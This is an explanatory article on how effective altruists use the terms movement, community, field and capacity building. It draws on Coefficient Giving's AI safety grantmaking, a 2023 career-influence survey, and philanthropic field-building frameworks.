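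The team's grants provide some support for Gleiberman's argument. Zabel wrote that the team sometimes funded projects for their value to movement building, and that its motives could then differ from those of the people running them. Open Philanthropy's *Giving What We Can — General Support* categorizes a $600,000 grant as growing the community focused on global catastrophic risks, although Giving What We Can began as a pledge to fight poverty. But Open Philanthropy published both the grant and its purpose, and Gleiberman herself described the agenda as hidden in plain sight. She noted that 80,000 Hours had publicly ranked AI and existential risk at the top of its list since 2016. She also did not doubt that people on both sides of the divide were sincere.

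One reader of Gleiberman's paper replied on the EA Forum that the ambiguity is inherent in asking how to do the most good, because the answer is bed nets on some assumptions and AI safety on others. That explains why EA has two answers, but not why newcomers so often hear about poverty first. Her texts document the difference between audiences well, but they are weaker evidence that anyone intended newcomers to misunderstand, especially as she did not interview members. The 2023 name addresses part of her criticism, because applicants can see from it which problem the funder wants them to work on.

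### What the team funds

When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, it turned its focus areas into funds. The capacity-building team's grants now come from two of them, the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund. The second also pays for EA community work related to catastrophic risks. The team kept its members, structure and work.

Asya Bergal, who joined the team in 2021, wrote in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that it had 11 staff, a third of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers on AI. Several of its grantees focus on AI safety, including MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, BlueDot Impact, which runs courses, and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. Others are the old core of community building: CEA, 80,000 Hours and university groups. One EA Forum writer estimated that the team supplied 80%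 of CEA's budget in 2023, and objected that this gave CEA a reason to favour catastrophic risks over the other causes its members care about.

Bergal sorts most of the work that changes careers into four kinds:

- **Content**, such as books, blogs and videos. A few works have enormous influence and most have little.
- **Groups** at universities or in cities. She suspects that groups inside companies or professions would also do well.
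- **Training**, such as courses, fellowships and bootcamps.
- **Events**, such as conferences and retreats, where newcomers can talk to people already in the field.

Training and events can work without being exceptionally good, which makes them a safer choice than content for most people. Bergal speculates that meeting others at the same stage makes changing careers feel like a real option to someone who had only read about the ideas online. Career advice, shared offices and discussion sites such as LessWrong also count as capacity building, though they don't fit neatly into the four kinds.

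Open Philanthropy relabelled its older grants, so its grants database can mislead anyone tracing the term. *Aaron Mayer — Effective Altruism Community Growth Projects* records $85,000 awarded in July 2022 for growing the EA community. The page gives the focus area as Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, a name the team did not yet have when the grant was made.

Spending on capacity building in 2026 is harder to determine. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and projects over $1 billion in 2026. It gives no separate figure for capacity building.

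### The multiplier argument

Bergal wrote her post because she thought people in EA and AI safety were much less keen on capacity building than its results deserved. She begins with what she calls the multiplier effect. If you spend a little time persuading an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their career, instead of spending that time on direct work yourself, and you succeed, you nearly double your lifetime's impact. The argument resembles the haste consideration but does not include the claim that earlier recruits are worth more.

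Bergal says it depends on how good your own direct work would have been and how easily you can persuade people as talented as you are. As with the haste consideration, it also matters what your friend would have done otherwise. Suppose that careers last 40 years and that recruiting your friend takes one. Together you do 78 years of direct work instead of 40, or 1.95 times as much. If your friend would have joined five years later anyway, you have added only five years to your own 39, for a total of 44, or 1.1 times as much. If you brought the change forward by six months, you have lost half a year of direct work overall.

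Some of the people Bergal quotes describe small effects of this kind. Catherine Brewer, who now makes grants in AI governance at Coefficient Giving, guessed that knowing people at Oxford who already thought about AI safety had sped her up by about six months. Her colleague Julian Hazell would probably have entered the field without the grant and fellowship that helped him. Others report much larger effects. Marius Hobbhahn said that Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation he runs, would definitely not exist without MATS. Bergal acknowledges that she picked these examples. Small effects can also justify a programme if it reaches enough people, since speeding up ten careers by six months each adds five years of work.

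### The 2023 survey

Her broader evidence comes from surveys that the team ran in 2020 and 2023 among people working on catastrophic risks or likely to do so. Respondents included staff at AI companies and safety organisations, and promising people early in their careers. The team asked them to name the four most important influences on their career path, without suggesting any answers. Of the 329 respondents in 2023, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups came first with 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20% and EA conferences with 12%. Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing received 11%.

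The team found some of its respondents through the capacity-building organisations it was assessing, and people may have thought of those organisations more readily because their funder was asking. Bergal points out both problems and says the team tries to correct for them when it uses the data itself. Respondents might also have had the same careers without the influences they named. The results cannot show how many other people attended the same groups and conferences but did something else, because the team surveyed people who had entered the field or seemed likely to.

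The survey is also weaker evidence for today's AI programmes than for the older EA ones. It mainly reflects the years 2020 to 2022, when more people came to AI safety through effective altruism. Only 2% of respondents named MATS, which was then new, and 2% named the online version of the AI Safety Fundamentals course. Bergal warns against treating the figures as current, though she thinks many of the same influences still matter. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the survey but calls the programmes "fieldbuilding" projects.

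Bergal claims that many of the people whom the larger AI safety organisations are now hiring could found or help start capacity-building organisations, and would do more good that way. She admits she has no rigorous way to compare the two. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told her he did not know how many of them had the ability, but that those who did should seriously consider it. He thought it very unclear whether Redwood's approach or MATS's had done more for technical research. He and the others she quotes in support work for Coefficient Giving or Redwood, and Coefficient Giving has recently recommended giving Redwood more than $70 million.

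### Objections to the case for AI safety

Readers on LessWrong, where Bergal also published the post, asked whether there was still time for newcomers to contribute. One thought that perhaps half of the people who start working on AI safety in the coming year would never catch up with AI systems as researchers. Bergal replied that newcomers, including some university students, often do useful work within a year, and that short timelines mainly weaken the case for programmes aimed at schoolchildren. Another commenter said that most of the field's impact comes from helping people understand the risks rather than from research.

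These replies show that recruits can still be useful, but a short horizon reduces the multiplier. If only the next three years matter and you spend the first recruiting a friend, the two of you do four years of work in total instead of the three you would have done alone, a gain of a third. So capacity building has to be quick, or reach many people at once, to beat direct work.

Some readers worried about the work that recruits give up. One had met dozens of people who seemed under pressure to work on AI whatever their background, and asked why someone with ten years' experience feeding the homeless should switch. Others answered that the field also needs managers, recruiters and communicators, and one knew two doctors from public health who now do exceptional work on AI risk. Two examples do not show how often such a move is worthwhile, and Whittlestone's point about experienced specialists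 still applies.

The most serious objection was that capacity building supplies workers to the companies making AI more powerful. A defender gave a hypothetical example of 10,000 people working on AI capabilities and 1,000 on safety. If MATS sends 500 people to each side, the ratio of capabilities to safety workers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. In reality far fewer go into capabilities. The defender cited a survey of MATS alumni in which 49% worked on alignment or control and 1.4% on capabilities, and another commenter put the long-run ratio of safety to capabilities jobs at 8:1. But a better ratio is reassuring only if safety work can keep pace with capabilities. In the hypothetical example, the capabilities workforce also grows by 5%, which is harmful if the main need is more time.

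Another reader suggested that this work has probably done more harm than good, if one loosely counts the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among its results. Bergal answered that anyone who blames the movement for speeding up AI must also credit it with the wider effort to prevent catastrophes. She thought that without the movement, the world would be facing the same risks less prepared, and that slower AI progress would not have given people much more useful time. She expects today's programmes to speed up AI much less than earlier ones may have, because so much money and talent now enter the industry without them.

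One commenter agreed that the benefits must count too, but thought that some capacity building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. As a rough test, the commenter asked whether people end up in jobs that reward them for helping others understand accurately what is happening, or in jobs that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves. By that test, a fellowship could do harm by sending its graduates to AI companies, even if they all joined safety teams.

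## How movement, community, field and capacity building differ

Coefficient Giving funds university groups and conferences as capacity building, CEA runs them as community building, and 80,000 Hours lists similar AI safety programmes under fieldbuilding. So the activity alone rarely tells you which term applies. It helps more to ask what the work should leave behind, whom it is for, and what result would count as success. In EA usage, the answers are roughly these:

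| Term | What it builds | Whom it serves | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement building | A larger or stronger body of people acting for a shared goal | The cause | The goal comes closer because more people work for it, or work better |
| Community building | Groups, friendships and shared norms | The members, and the cause through them | Members stay, trust each other and do more good than they would alone |
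| Field building | Trained people, institutions, knowledge and careers in one area | Anyone working on the problem | The area keeps attracting people and money without its first backers |
| Capacity building | The number and ability of people available for a task | Whoever has chosen the task | More people can do the task, or do it better |

### The same words outside EA

Activists talked about movement building long before EA existed. Everyday Activism Network's *What Is Movement Building?* (2021) defines it as growing and sustaining movements over time. Grassroots organising happens at the level of individuals and communities, while coalition building is for shorter campaigns on particular issues. The movements it describes challenge people in power, succeed by winning over enough of the public, and give a leading voice to those who suffer most from the problem.

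EA shares activist movements' interest in growing and lasting, but little else. It has seldom sought mass support, and those it hopes to help are mostly not its members. Some of them, such as farmed animals and future generations, could not be members. Activists also worry about what happens when a movement acquires rules and salaries and its organisers move "off the streets and into offices". CEA, by contrast, was set up partly so that its founders could hire staff.

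Community building usually starts with a place and is meant to benefit the people who already live there. The Ford Family Foundation (2023), for example, employs coordinators to support community building across a large rural region. EA organisers have to create a community from people who share an idea, and most of the benefit is supposed to go to outsiders. An EA group that only made its members happier would therefore disappoint its funders, even though the same result would count as success for a neighbourhood project.

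Charities and development agencies usually use "capacity building" to mean strengthening an existing organisation or government, for instance by training a health ministry's accountants. Everyday Activism Network uses the phrase in much the same way when it recommends regular donations, which let movements plan ahead and build capacity between crises. In both cases, the ministry or movement keeps its own aims. When Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) uses the phrase, the capacity is spread across everyone who works on global catastrophic risks, and the funder has chosen the problem. An aid worker might expect a "capacity-building grant" to produce a stronger institution, while Coefficient Giving might expect it to lead twenty people to change careers.

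### Field building in philanthropy

Foundations have given field building the most detailed definition of the four. *The Strong Field Framework* (2009), a guide from the James Irvine Foundation, describes a field as a community of organisations and individuals who work towards a common goal with a set of common approaches. The consultancy Bridgespan developed the framework, which has five components:

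- a shared identity, which holds the others together
- standards of practice, including training
- a knowledge base
- leadership and grassroots support
- funding and supportive policy

The James Irvine Foundation advised funders to draw a field's boundaries narrowly. "Foster care" is too broad because the people in it disagree too much about goals and methods, while "early childhood education" works well. By this standard, AI safety is plausibly a field, but it is doubtful that EA is one, because people who distribute bed nets and people who study neural networks have few working methods in common, though both may want to do the most good.

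Bridgespan later changed the list to six headings in *Field Building Characteristics & Actors*: knowledge base, actors, field-level agenda, infrastructure, resources and public sector systems. Shared identity is no longer a heading, though the actors should still have a common vision. Philanthropists, too, use many terms for similar work. Bridgespan's *Field Building for Equitable Systems Change* lists ecosystem development, system orchestration, collective action and network weaving as related concepts.

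A field can grow without progress on the problem it addresses. From 2011 to 2023, the Heising-Simons Foundation spent about $107 million on the field of early mathematics education in the United States, through 194 grants to 84 organisations. *Evaluating Field-Level Progress Toward Systems Change* (Nothmann, Farnham and colleagues, 2026) reports that prominent journals published 304 articles on the subject in 2018–2022, up from 50 in the five years leading up to 2012. Among grantees who answered a survey, 59% agreed that early maths had become a higher priority in public policy. Meanwhile, fourth-grade maths scores stayed largely flat or fell.

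Nothmann and colleagues think the field's growth lays the groundwork for better scores later. They may be right, since the campaign for marriage equality took more than four decades. But grantees are not neutral judges of their funder's success, and a funder who accepts this reasoning could wait a very long time to learn that the work had failed.

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) studied how young fields developed, partly to learn how Open Philanthropy might support research on the risks of advanced AI. He concluded that most of the obvious methods of growing a field have been tried and often work. These include workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres for academic research, and student clubs, local gatherings and popular media for advocacy communities. EA has used both sets of methods, which is one reason its vocabulary is so mixed.

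Muehlhauser's fullest example is bioethics. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for a new institute of ethics, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84% of schools required one in medical ethics or bioethics by 1984. A new profession had taken over a subject that doctors regarded as theirs. Muehlhauser thought the funders had done the obvious things and been lucky, because organised medicine in America had neglected the subject and left room for outsiders.

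Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology were less successful. Their advocates appealed to the public before they had done much technical work, and disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields, who became opponents. Muehlhauser thinks this plausibly stunted both fields. If so, outreach that suits a movement can harm a field. His more encouraging conclusion, that the usual methods often work, calls for some caution because he chose cases partly for how well historians had covered them, and historians tend not to write about fields that never developed.

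### Rival schemes within EA

In one glossary on the EA Forum, movement building is the umbrella term for community infrastructure (such as conferences, wikis and shared houses), community building (influencing individuals to act on EA's principles, often through groups) and field development (creating or changing academic disciplines). Professionalisation, which turns an activity into a proper career, is closely related to field development. None of these activities has to use the EA name. The glossary has no entry for capacity building.

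An organiser in Berlin instead separates the terms by purpose, saying that community building is for the people involved and movement building is for the cause. In the organiser's account, many EA groups begin with members who enjoy each other's company and neglect the reading lists. Their leaders then doubt their impact and replace the pub evenings with career programmes and one-to-one meetings. The organiser thinks this is usually a mistake, because people who feel safe together go on to start things. For example, one member of the Berlin group asked how to set up retreats on AI safety.

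The organiser also cites Project Aristotle, Google's study of why some of its teams did better than others. The most important factor was psychological safety, meaning that people could admit mistakes or ask questions without fear of embarrassment. Google's teams already had jobs to do and managers who expected results, which weakens the comparison. A commenter brought up a model in which high safety and low accountability produce a "comfort zone", and suggested that a friendly group that skips its reading might be in one.

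The organiser who runs EA Netherlands borrowed a third scheme from a briefing on social change. It divides the work into four approaches and gives a historical example of each:

- **Movement support**, which mobilises people. It made up perhaps 60% of the American civil rights movement's effort.
- **Field building**, which creates knowledge and trains professionals, as in public health.
- **Network development**, which connects people and organisations, as in the founding of the United Nations.
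- **Promoting the uptake of practices by organisations**, as when fair trade campaigners persuade companies to change how they buy.

The Dutch organiser guessed that EA's mix was 20% movement support, 40% field building, 35% network development and 5% uptake of practices, and would have preferred 25%, 50%, 15% and 10% respectively. The guess rested on "little more than vibes", and it is unclear whether the percentages refer to money, staff time or something else. They are best read as showing the direction of change the organiser wanted, towards more work with the rest of society and less time spent by people in EA talking to each other.

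These schemes differ most in where they place field building. The glossary treats it as a kind of movement building, so anyone who does more field building also does more movement building. The Dutch scheme treats the two as separate categories, each with a share of the same 100%. A proposal to "shift from movement building to field building" therefore makes sense in the Dutch scheme but little sense in the glossary's. The Berlin distinction doesn't match the categories in either scheme, since a single evening can serve both the members and the cause.

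Organisers often use "community building" as an umbrella term. On a panel at EA Global in Boston in 2023, Jessica McCurdy of CEA applied it to broad outreach, student groups, the EA Forum, EA Global and headhunting for particular jobs. Another panellist called community building one of the best ways to build capacity.

### Field, network or talent

Some people have proposed replacing the idea of a community altogether. MacAskill's *Defining Effective Altruism* divided EA into an intellectual project, or "research field", and a practical one, or "social movement". In 2023 he leaned towards the research field and hoped that EA would become more like philosophy, medicine or economics than like a club, a movement or an identity. He thought EA had the worst of both worlds, because outsiders saw it as a single body but it lacked the close coordination of one.

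His favourite comparison was analytic philosophy. Nobody owns the field, and it has no strict conditions of membership. Philosophers disagree about nearly everything, and when they lack a service, one of them sets it up. For example, two philosophers who thought they could run a better journal founded *Philosophers' Imprint*, which became very successful.

The Dutch organiser replied that EA is very much a movement. MacAskill defines it as one, CEA's groups programme supports one, and the press describes it as one. EA has to persuade people to give away money or change careers for the benefit of strangers, and movements are better at that than academic disciplines are. MacAskill could answer that a field can be practical too, since medicine has clinicians as well as researchers, but patients come to doctors because they want treatment, so doctors don't have to do this kind of persuading.

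EA's funding is also more concentrated than philosophy's. MacAskill estimated that Open Philanthropy supplied around 70% of the money for EA movement building. Concentrated funding can also be a problem in philanthropic field building. Nothmann and colleagues describe an evaluation of Liberation Ventures, which supports the American movement for reparations. The evaluators credited the organization with bringing in new donors, but warned that it could become a gatekeeper and overshadow grassroots groups.

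In *Community vs network*, Nash (2019) argued for paying more attention to people who know about EA and use its ideas but seldom come to events. They might be senior civil servants or academics who look for advice once every few years, when they make a donation or consider a new job. Nash wanted to offer each of them one to three useful contacts through groups based on career or cause instead of city.

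He assumed that these people made up about 90% of everyone interested in EA and had the same average impact as the other 10%. Even if active members had three times as much impact each, the wider network would still account for three quarters of the total. The two groups would have equal impact only if each active member had nine times as much. One commenter objected that EA organisations believed people's impact could differ by 100 times or more. At 100 times, active members would account for about 92% of the total.

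Nash answered that the network probably has its own exceptional people, and more of them. Neither side had data on how impact was distributed between the two groups. Where an organiser should spend the next hour depends on how much the organiser can change what someone does, and the totals for each group don't show this. Another commenter thought EA had much less influence over the network than over its own members.

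One reader objected to cause groups because, two years earlier, they would have joined one on poverty or climate change, made friends there, and been less likely to move to a cause that later seemed more important. Nash thought groups could admit people who already understood EA, and that newcomers who found nobody interested in their cause might leave.

"Network" can also refer to ties beyond EA or ties within it. The EA Forum's *Network building* defines the term as extending the EA network to people and organisations outside EA, and includes High Impact Athletes among its examples. The Dutch organiser uses "network development" mainly for ties among effective altruists. Both Nash and the Dutch organiser wanted EA to look outwards, but because they used the word differently, Nash asked for more network building and the Dutch organiser asked for less network development.

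A looser network appeals partly because a close community can be hard on its members. *Should there be a community around EA?* describes people who look for support in the same place they apply for jobs, and who could lose friends, colleagues and partners all at once if their standing fell. Manheim (2022), in *EA is a global community but should it be*, raised related concerns after the collapse of FTX. The Berlin organiser had seen the same strain in casual conference chats that felt like job interviews, but wanted more warmth in response, because making EA purely professional would discourage the trusting conversations that help people do difficult things.

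Jonas Vollmer, who used to run EA Funds, preferred the term "talent development" because he thought "community building" sounded too inward-looking. He suggested asking whether a programme would still make sense if EA did not exist. In his view, a good programme helps people grow and do useful work rather than moving them along a funnel to improve shallow metrics. He also wanted programmes to cover subjects outside EA's usual range, such as optimal taxation and cybersecurity.

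One objection is that talent development leaves out much of what effective altruists do to change the world, and one critic wanted a far more comprehensive "social change portfolio". There is also some tension within the proposal, because Vollmer thought that much of the work should be passing on EA's culture, which affects how much good people do and which measures of talent tend to miss. That is close to what other organisers mean by community building, so the new name would mainly remind them of the work's purpose.

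### Six test cases

The table applies each scheme to six activities. Most entries extend a scheme's definitions to cases that its author did not discuss.

| Activity | EA Forum glossary | Berlin organiser | Dutch organiser | Main result, using the four definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pub meet-up | Community building | Community building, perhaps both | Network development | Community building |
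| University introductory course on EA | Community building | Movement building | Movement support | Movement building |
| EA Global conference | Community infrastructure | Both | Network development | Community building |
| Research training programme such as MATS | Field development or professionalisation | Movement building | Field building | Field building |
| New academic institute | Field development | Movement building | Field building | Field building |
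| Donor who funds bed nets | Direct work | Neither | Outside the scheme | Direct work |

The table omits "capacity building" because a funder could apply the term to any row except the last. The term distinguishes meta work from direct work, but not one kind of meta work from another.

The Dutch organiser and a commenter discussed how to classify the introductory course, as the commenter found it hard to tell movement support from field building. The organiser called it movement support, because it neither advances EA as a research field nor trains researchers to a professional level. The commenter agreed and added that the course still helps the field in the long run, since many participants go on to work in it. Both points are true, but it is better to classify an activity by what it directly produces. If eventual effects counted, a pub meet-up where somebody chose a research career would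 also be field building, and the categories would be useless. The course directly produces people who understand EA's ideas and may act on them, whether or not they ever attend a social event. About 60 people completed the Dutch groups' course in 2021 and around 400 in 2022, and the organiser hoped for thousands.

They also discussed how to classify donations. The organiser would count a gift to a priorities research institute as field building and a gift to CEA as movement support and network development. A gift for bed nets falls outside the scheme because it does not spread the use of evidence in doing good, although the donor may well be an effective altruist. In a footnote, the organiser suggested that such a donor was building the field of global health. That stretches the term, because buying nets does not produce new researchers, institutions or methods, whereas paying for a trial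 of a better net might. The commenter wondered about the donor's contribution to a culture of effective giving. That is best treated separately, because buying nets is direct work and persuading a friend to buy some is movement building.

Training programmes are hard to classify because the people who run them may describe them by their origins. A panellist in Boston cited a summer research programme at Stanford as an example of community building. It had about 70 participants, and an internship there largely started work on governing AI through control of computing power. Judged by its results, the programme was field building. Like MATS, it also passes Vollmer's test, which a course meant to introduce EA cannot pass. The same panellist was surprised by how many members of an AI safety group later became involved in EA, so a programme that does not ask for commitment to EA may still produce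 it.

When one of these terms appears in an unfamiliar text, it helps to know what the organisers are building, for which cause, and whether they expect recruits to identify with EA. A project that trains researchers in AI safety, whatever they think of EA, is field building even if it is called "community building". When a "capacity building" grant pays for a student EA group, the funder may be thinking of catastrophic risks while the students who join are still deciding between causes.
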